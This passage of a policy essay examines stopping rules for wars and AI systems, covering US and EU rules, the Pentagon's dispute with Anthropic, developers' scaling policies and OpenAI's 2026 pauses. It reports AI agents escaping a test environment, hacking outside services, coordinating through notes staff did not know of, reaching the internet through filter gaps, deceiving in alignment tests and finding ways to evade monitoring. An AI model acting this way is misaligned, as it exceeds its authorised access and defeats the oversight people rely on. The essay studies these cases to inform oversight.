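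Cochran's explanation is that critics can still blame new leaders for fighting a war badly, giving up too early or accepting poor terms, even if they didn't start it. The Soviet Union left Afghanistan only under Mikhail Gorbachev, its fourth leader of the war. France changed governments nine times during its war in Indochina before Pierre Mendès-France ended it. Richard Nixon, who inherited Vietnam from a president of the other party, kept American forces fighting for four years. Cochran adds that new leaders need the support of senior officers to protect them from the charge of giving up too early. Monro's recommendation had that support, since Monro was a general and two of the three corps commanders backed it.

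### Did the new leader end the war, or did the war bring in the new leader?

Stanley (2009), in *Ending the Korean War*, argues that wars can drag on until there is a change in the group that controls foreign policy, which may include more people than the head of government. Leaders may benefit from the fighting, fail to learn that it is going badly, or want to stop when allies or domestic opponents won't let them. In Korea, the fighting had reached a stalemate, and negotiators spent more than a year arguing about prisoners of war. Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, Joseph Stalin died in March, and the two sides signed an armistice in July.

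*The Equifinality of War Termination* (Stanley and Sawyer, 2009) reports a very strong link between changes of governing coalition and the end of wars, using data on wars from 1862 to 1990 and a newer data set of countries at war between 1945 and 2006.

Failing wars also bring down governments, so if voters elect an opposition party because it promises to end a war, the new government may only be carrying out a decision the public has already made. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev makes this objection to Stanley's work. Stalin's death was not a response to the war, so it offers better evidence than most changes of leader. But Slantchev notes that Eisenhower could also threaten to escalate as Truman could not, because Truman's unpopular mobilisation had by then produced the forces to do it. A *RUSI Journal* article, also called *Ending the Korean War*, instead credits an international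 effort to negotiate at the United Nations.

Croco tested a related possibility, that countries doing badly in a war choose successors with no connection to it. Among 96 new leaders, neither recent battlefield performance nor the predecessor's removal because of the war clearly predicted whether the successor was culpable. This is only weak evidence against the possibility, because the estimates were imprecise. Removing a leader because of the war could have cut the odds of a culpable successor by about four-fifths, or nearly doubled them.

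Quiroz Flores (2012), in *A Competing Risks Model of War Termination and Leader Change*, modelled the ending of wars and changes of leader together instead of assuming that wars do not affect who holds power. A change of leader never made a war more likely to end in systems where the leader depends on many supporters, such as democracies, and never made it less likely to end in autocracies. The effect of a change also faded as a war went on. If this is right, waiting for an election is a poor remedy in long wars, when democracies need a remedy most.

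Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, argues that the type of successor may matter more than the change of leader itself. During Sierra Leone's war with the Revolutionary United Front, junior officers led a coup in 1992 and senior members of the ruling junta led another in 1996. People who helped run a war may have as much reason to defend it as the leader they remove.

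A leader might also be able to end a failing war without leaving office, by shifting the blame to someone else. Quiroz Flores and colleagues found that replacing the foreign minister made a government more likely to end a war in defeat, but only after they adjusted for the possibility that losing wars also led to ministers being replaced. That adjustment relied partly on leaders' natural deaths. The main sample had only eight of these, and they did not clearly predict changes of minister, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

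If fear of blame does keep leaders fighting, a public review could help a leader who is willing to stop, with less political damage than dismissing a minister would cause. The leader could cite the reviewers' findings as a reason to stop, and senior officers could endorse them. But Bush could have cited such a review in December 2006 and did not want to.

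## What rules govern a state's decision to stop using an AI system?

As of December 2026, American civilian agencies must stop using a high-impact AI system that lacks certain safeguards. The American armed forces must be able to switch off an autonomous weapon that behaves in unintended ways, but their main published rules don't specify any test result that would require them to do so. The European Union's AI Act excludes military systems. In 2026, the day before a war began, the Pentagon ordered an end to its own use of an AI model, but the reason it gave was a dispute over terms of use.

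### Civilian agencies in the United States

Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set the current rules for federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, and his memorandum is known as M-25-21. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, their safety or critical infrastructure. An agency using such a system must:

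- test it before deployment;
- write an impact assessment that compares it with the existing process;
- monitor it for harm and loss of performance;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep it under human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- offer the people it affects a human review and an appeal, where appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" using it. Agencies also need a plan for suspending a system that performs below "an appropriate level", and must permanently stop using it if they can't adequately reduce the risk.

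The default is therefore to stop using the system, which is unusual, but the rule sets no performance threshold. Each agency decides what level of performance is appropriate, and most of the practices concern procedure. An agency could test a benefits system, find that it gets one case in five wrong, record the result, have an official accept the risk, and arguably still comply.

The agency also does the measuring. An independent reviewer must examine the impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency and counts as independent if they did not help develop the system. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk. Vought encourages agencies to give this role to someone accountable for the results of the work the AI supports, who will often be the system's sponsor. If the agency cannot access the underlying model, it can send test data to the vendor and use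 the results the vendor returns.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers need renewing every year, and the agency must report each one to the budget office within 30 days and normally publish a summary. These conditions discourage waivers somewhat. But the chief AI officer's job includes promoting AI in the agency, and the exception for critical operations becomes easier to use as the agency grows more dependent on the system, for example if it has dismantled its old process and kept no fallback.

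M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and it exempts intelligence agencies from its minimum practices. Its list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes attack and active defence that could seriously injure people, but most AI that the armed forces would use in this way is probably part of a national security system and therefore not covered.

### Autonomous weapons

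The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, and guided weapons that attack targets a person has chosen. Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. A project that doesn't get approval stops. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

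Once a weapon is in the field, the default becomes to keep using it. Under the directive's ethical principles, AI should be "governable", which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This requires a way to shut the system off but sets no conditions for when someone must do so. The service that owns the weapon has to monitor it, but a change in its design or surroundings leads to more testing rather than automatic withdrawal.

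The directive favours repair over abandonment. Before a weapon is fielded, officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Repair will often be right, since an update may fix a simple software fault. But the directive doesn't limit how many repairs a sponsor can attempt, which leaves the problem that Adner and Levinthal called the impossibility of proving failure. A Pentagon official is already responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy. The Pentagon could turn these into a stopping rule by requiring the services to withdraw any fielded weapon that fails to meet them.

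The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need". The officials who can request a waiver are the ones who would otherwise carry out the review, and the directive sets no expiry date for waivers. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would require the defence secretary to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. It would not give Congress the power to refuse a waiver.

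Outsiders can check little of this. The Pentagon would not discuss its reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and AI that is not part of a weapon. It may therefore not cover a language model that summarises intelligence for the people choosing targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole process, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

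A directive is easier to change than a law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise this one by early September and to review it every year, so its 2023 provisions are not settled. Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, warned Hegseth about a rapid rewrite and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' control over the use of force. Congress could put such protections into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved detailed rules, while the House version of the defence bill mostly left the details to the Pentagon.

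### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a fairly strong stopping rule for civilian uses. An organisation must stop using a high-risk system, at least temporarily, if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the supplier and the national authority, which can order the system's withdrawal. Authorities can temporarily allow a system into use before the normal checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

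The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so each government decides whether to set rules for when its military must stop using a system. If a police force starts using a military system, the Act does apply to that use, so the police could be required to suspend a model that the Act would let the army keep using.

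### The Pentagon orders itself off Claude

Early in 2026 the American armed forces relied heavily on Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. In early March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic had until recently supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told the Pentagon to make suppliers accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards because it was concerned about mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

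On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, gave it six months to hand over its services to another provider, and said, "This decision is final" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

The Pentagon's stated reason for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was control over how the military could use the model, not evidence of unsafe behavior. According to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon said the issue was "the military being able to use technology for all lawful purposes" and that no vendor could insert itself into the chain of command. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company's exceptions concerned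 broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The company sued on 9 March.

The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, did use the language of risk. In a March memo reported by CBS News, Davies warned that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities, with "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". The systems from which commanders had to remove Claude included some for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. But Breaking Defense (2026) found that a second memo, almost identical to the first, no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The deadline moved as well:

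| Order | Date in 2026 | Deadline for removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo | 6 March | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo | 2 April | 29 September |

The Pentagon kept using Claude during the war with Iran. Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, ran Claude during the early strikes, according to a June 2026 article in The Next Web. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven. By then the war had gone through its first campaign, a ceasefire and renewed fighting.

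Keeping Claude for those months could have been reasonable even if the Pentagon believed its own warnings, because removing it from a targeting system at the start of a war might have been more dangerous. Or officials may never have thought the model very risky. They published no estimate of the risk or of the downsides of removing Claude sooner, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

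The order had several parts of a good stopping rule. It set a date on which use would end by default. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative" and a plan for reducing the risk. A state can evidently impose such a rule on itself in wartime, but the leaders who issued this one wanted to be rid of the supplier. It is much less clear that they would impose one on a system they had championed and still wanted.

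The timetable would be worrying if the model really had been misaligned. If such a model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in each month of use, the chance of at least one disaster over seven months would be 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 7%. Withdrawing a model slowly is partly a decision to continue using it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Civilian agencies seem to have found it easier to leave. Defense One (2026) reports that many had stopped using the company's software within about a week of Trump's order.

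### The memorandum that followed

On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on national security AI, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, Biden's memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and set out concrete steps for protecting people's rights. Trump's memorandum does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly covers it. The White House argued in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that the old memorandum was outdated and burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

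NSPM-11 requires AI to be reliable and controllable and orders standard methods of testing, but it doesn't specify what result should end a system's use. The memorandum gave officials until 3 September to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, consistent where appropriate with rules for civilian agencies such as M-25-21. If that policy copied the civilian duty to discontinue, it would fill much of the gap.

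Trump's national security AI memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely see this rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Because the rule depends on the company's conduct, it might never apply to an unsafe model from a cooperative company.

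NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Otherwise, a supplier could switch off a system in the middle of a battle. But a developer is also among the most likely to discover that its model is misaligned. Under this rule it can warn the government but can't disable or materially modify the system without approval from officials who may have sponsored it.

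These officials may also lack the staff to judge a warning. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that a GAO audit found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70% understaffed. Nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and its main coordinating council had gone months without meeting.

| Rule | Who measures | What triggers withdrawal | Default | Who can waive it |
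| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-25-21 (US civilian agencies) | The agency, with an internal reviewer | Missing safeguards, or performance below a level the agency chooses | Use stops | The agency's chief AI officer |
| Directive 3000.09, before fielding | Pentagon testers and senior officials | Lack of approval | The weapon stays out of service | The deputy defence secretary |
| Directive 3000.09, after fielding | The service that owns the weapon, with Pentagon testers | Nothing automatic | Use continues | Nobody needs to |
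| NSPM-11 (US national security agencies) | Agency heads | A supplier's repeated breaches of policy | The contract ends | Agency heads, for up to a year |
| EU AI Act, civilian high-risk systems | The user and national authorities | A risk to health, safety or rights | The user suspends the system | Authorities can allow early use, but not continued use of a dangerous system |
| EU AI Act, military systems | Nobody under the Act | Nothing | Each state decides | Each state decides |

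### The school at Minab

During the war with Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Maven had helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

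The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, and it may have good reasons to keep some of them secret, such as protecting intelligence sources. But each explanation of the strike calls for a different response. If the intelligence was out of date, a planner without AI might have made the same mistake, and the remedy is to update the target records. If people trusted Maven's output too readily, the Pentagon might need to slow down targeting or stop using Maven for some of it. If officers ignored warnings, changing the software would achieve little.

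The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal from Maven before the Minab strike and for another reason, so the removal does not settle whether the system should stay in use. Any fault in the target records, in Palantir's software or in the way officers used it could remain after the change of model. Minab is a discouraging test of wartime review so far, because the department that carried out the strike also controls the findings, and the public cannot tell whether they support continued use of the system.

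### What makes public bodies cancel automated systems?

Civilian governments have abandoned many automated systems, often without a formal stopping rule. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Some agencies stopped using a system because they found it didn't work well enough. Others stopped after lawsuits, press investigations, protests or critical official reviews, often in combination.

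In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 cases, including systems run by companies. They found a common sequence in which people discover a harm, work out its cause, publicise the harm and argue with the organisation. A decision follows, and then the system is ended. Campaigns often moved back and forth between these stages.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a state can take to stop using an automated system. The government demanded repayment of welfare benefits using an automated calculation based on people's average income over a year. The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would need new legislation, but the government went ahead without it. It abandoned the method only in late 2019, when it was about to lose a lawsuit.

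Both studies covered only systems that organisations had abandoned. They can show what tends to come before a cancellation, but not how often a lawsuit or a bad test result leads to one, because they have no comparable set of harmful systems that stayed in use. They also don't show that every cancellation was right, since an agency might drop a useful system because of bad publicity.

The findings still suggest that harmful military AI will be harder to stop. Many of the civilian cases depended on people who knew a system had harmed them and could complain, and on journalists and courts that could examine it. People under attack in another country seldom know which software selected the target, and they have little chance of suing. If the system is classified, journalists can't inspect it. A wartime state would need to replace these outside pressures with reviewers who have access to the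 evidence and the power to act on it.

### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have wide discretion over when to use the blocking power. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Stopping would therefore be the default, much as it is under Directive 3000.09 for a weapon that has not yet entered service. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models'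 unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

These proposals mainly give the government power over developers, whose own stopping rules are a separate matter. A power to block a company's model does not oblige the armed forces to stop using one they already have. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could help by finding a fault that the model's military sponsors might have missed or preferred not to see, but someone would still have to require the Pentagon to act on their findings.

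## Have AI developers kept to their own stopping rules?

Most leading AI developers publish safety policies built on if-then commitments. A developer commits in advance to add safeguards, or to pause until it has them, if a model shows a certain ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, or a certain fault, such as deceiving its testers. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended such commitments in 2023, including readiness to pause if the safeguards aren't in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

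People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on rules for what to do if it does. But these rules are harder to keep than the one for the customs system. A failed trial makes a project look less valuable, whereas a dangerous ability usually appears in a model that is also better than earlier ones at useful work, so the developer has to pause when it has the most to sell.

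### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set levels of ability and the safeguards each one required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions since then. The main changes were these:

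| Date | Change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is well short of a threshold, instead of running tests fixed in advance; full evaluations every six months, not three | Mixed |
| March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research, but no promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time | Mixed |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser |
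| February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause; regular public risk reports | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure |
| April 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Looser |

In 2024 Anthropic admitted to small breaches of its own rules. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and doubled the interval between evaluations because, it said, the short interval had led to rushed tests. That is plausible, but a developer can usually end a breach quickly by rewriting the rule it missed.

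The February 2026 revision matters much more, because Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Two weeks earlier, the company had concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant update so far. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

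Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. This could be true, but whether a pause makes the world less safe depends on the size of the effect. Suppose Anthropic adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by going ahead, and its rivals add 6. A pause removes Anthropic's 2 points, so it makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' share above 8. In the policy, Anthropic argues for such an effect but doesn't estimate its size, and it concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

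The current version, in force since July 2026, contains two commitments to delay, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. This lapses once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
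- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their safeguards, and delay until it does.

"Highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped to double the pace of progress. The most likely case falls between the two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. In that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but the board and the trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals create anyway.

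The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be open to revision. Both descriptions are fair. Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the rule, but a promise to pause is a weak safeguard if the company can withdraw it when pausing starts to look harmful to its business.

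### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises it as limiting development and deployment according to a model's level of risk. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, has two thresholds. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations.

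The 2025 version also introduced a clause that allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, because a competitor's progress alone does not meet them.

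In its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold, or take other measures such as more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The September 2025 version was stricter in some ways, extending safety reviews to large internal deployments and addressing models that might resist their operators' control.

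### What set off OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been collaborating for months through notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this halt and a later two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

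On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It slowed Astra's development as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is the best example so far of an if-then commitment working, because OpenAI had written the threshold and the response more than a year earlier and acted without waiting for proof.

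The two-week pause is a less clear case. OpenAI attributes it to both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the first halt to July, before the finding on Astra. If Condon is right, an embarrassing incident started the pause and the written rule only helped prolong the slowdown.

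On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) mentioned the launch in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The framework permits the launch of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether they are.

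The second pause began with a single training run. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI stopped the run and several days later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

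A written safety case can work as a stopping rule even if nobody designed it as one. If one of its assumptions fails, so does the argument for continuing, and the sponsor has to write a new one. The safety case worked this way for the first run. Widening the pause was a separate decision. It came within hours of OpenAI disclosing that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer, so public pressure may have played a part.

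A third stop concerned alignment more directly. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour, so some standard existed before the result. Because it had not published a threshold, outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether OpenAI would have released one that failed by less.

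| Stop in 2026 | Trigger | Did OpenAI write the criterion beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July, runs with code or internet access | Hugging Face attack | No published criterion |
| August, Astra development | Possible Critical hacking ability | Yes |
| 20 September, one training run | Agent reached the internet | In effect, as an assumption in the safety case |
| Late September, all top models | The same gap in the filters | No published criterion |
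| September, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor alignment tests | Probably, but without a published threshold |

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it had a good fallback in GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a developer would withdraw a model its customers already depended on.

### Rules written after the incidents

OpenAI has since written more specific rules. Under the August rules, its safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

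OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, goes further. The company now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use and again before release, so each wider use needs a new decision, as each stage does in staged funding. Frontier training runs offline. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. When a model reached the internet in September, people had to decide what to do.

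These rules can trigger an automatic stop only if the monitors detect the event. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI reports that when it set its own models to attack the new defences, they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. It is better for OpenAI's testers to find such routes than for a model in training to find them.

OpenAI also wrote on 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

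### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

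Limited ability is a worrying basis for a stopping rule, since it is the one protection that disappears as models improve. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests catch 30% of such models and never raise a false alarm. A rule triggered only by a failed test would miss 70% of the dangerously misaligned models, and a clean result would lower the chance that a model is one of them only from 10% to about 7% (0.07/0.97).

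METR's work at OpenAI shows why access matters. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. METR also reported that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning (RL) runs when the testing began. In August, OpenAI had written that its earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments and "frontier RL training runs". The two accounts may refer to different systems or dates, but an outsider with only OpenAI's account would not have known about the possible discrepancy.

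Both companies now let assessors work inside them:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
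| Power to stop a model | None | None |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have more power and independence. They work for a regulator that can restrict the bank's business, and the bank can't remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and can presumably end the arrangements, though an assessor who can publish still has some influence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address some of the usual threats to a reviewer's independence.

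### Should perplexity trigger a limit?

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words, or fragments of words, and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, the perplexity is:

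exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The measure is useful for a stopping rule because it is a single number, is easy to calculate, and usually improves steadily as developers use more computing power, so they can see a limit coming. Tests of particular skills, by contrast, often become useless once models score close to 100%.

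On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the strongest, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or at working alone for days without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A developer close to the limit could shift its computing power from improving prediction to reinforcement learning. Both of OpenAI's pauses involved that kind of training, so a perplexity limit could move effort towards the work that has caused the most trouble.

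Developers would also have to use the same text and the same way of counting words. OpenAI's published record measures how well its models predict OpenAI's own code, which it can hardly share with competitors. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of new text, but it would need access to each developer's unreleased models.

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a limit, and the first safety check would concern how well people can monitor the model. That answers part of Kaplan's criticism. A perplexity limit could reasonably trigger a requirement to present a safety argument, provided that a high score on a hacking or autonomy test could trigger it too. Perplexity can't show whether the argument is good, since an aligned and a misaligned model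 may predict text equally well. The proposal doesn't set the level of the first limit or define what counts as passing the check.

### How far does commercial rivalry resemble war?

Rivalry puts the same kind of pressure on a stopping rule as war does. In both, the value of continuing depends on what an opponent is doing, much of the evidence is secret, and the people who want to continue can always say that the other side won't wait. All three developers have written clauses that loosen, or could loosen, their commitments because of rivals.

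AI companies are a milder test of stopping rules than armies, though, because a two-week pause may drive away some customers, whereas an army that switches off a missile-warning system may lose a city. The company can also keep selling its previous model and negotiate with its competitors, which enemies at war can seldom do. Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, Siddiqui reports. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively and for government measures that change their incentives.

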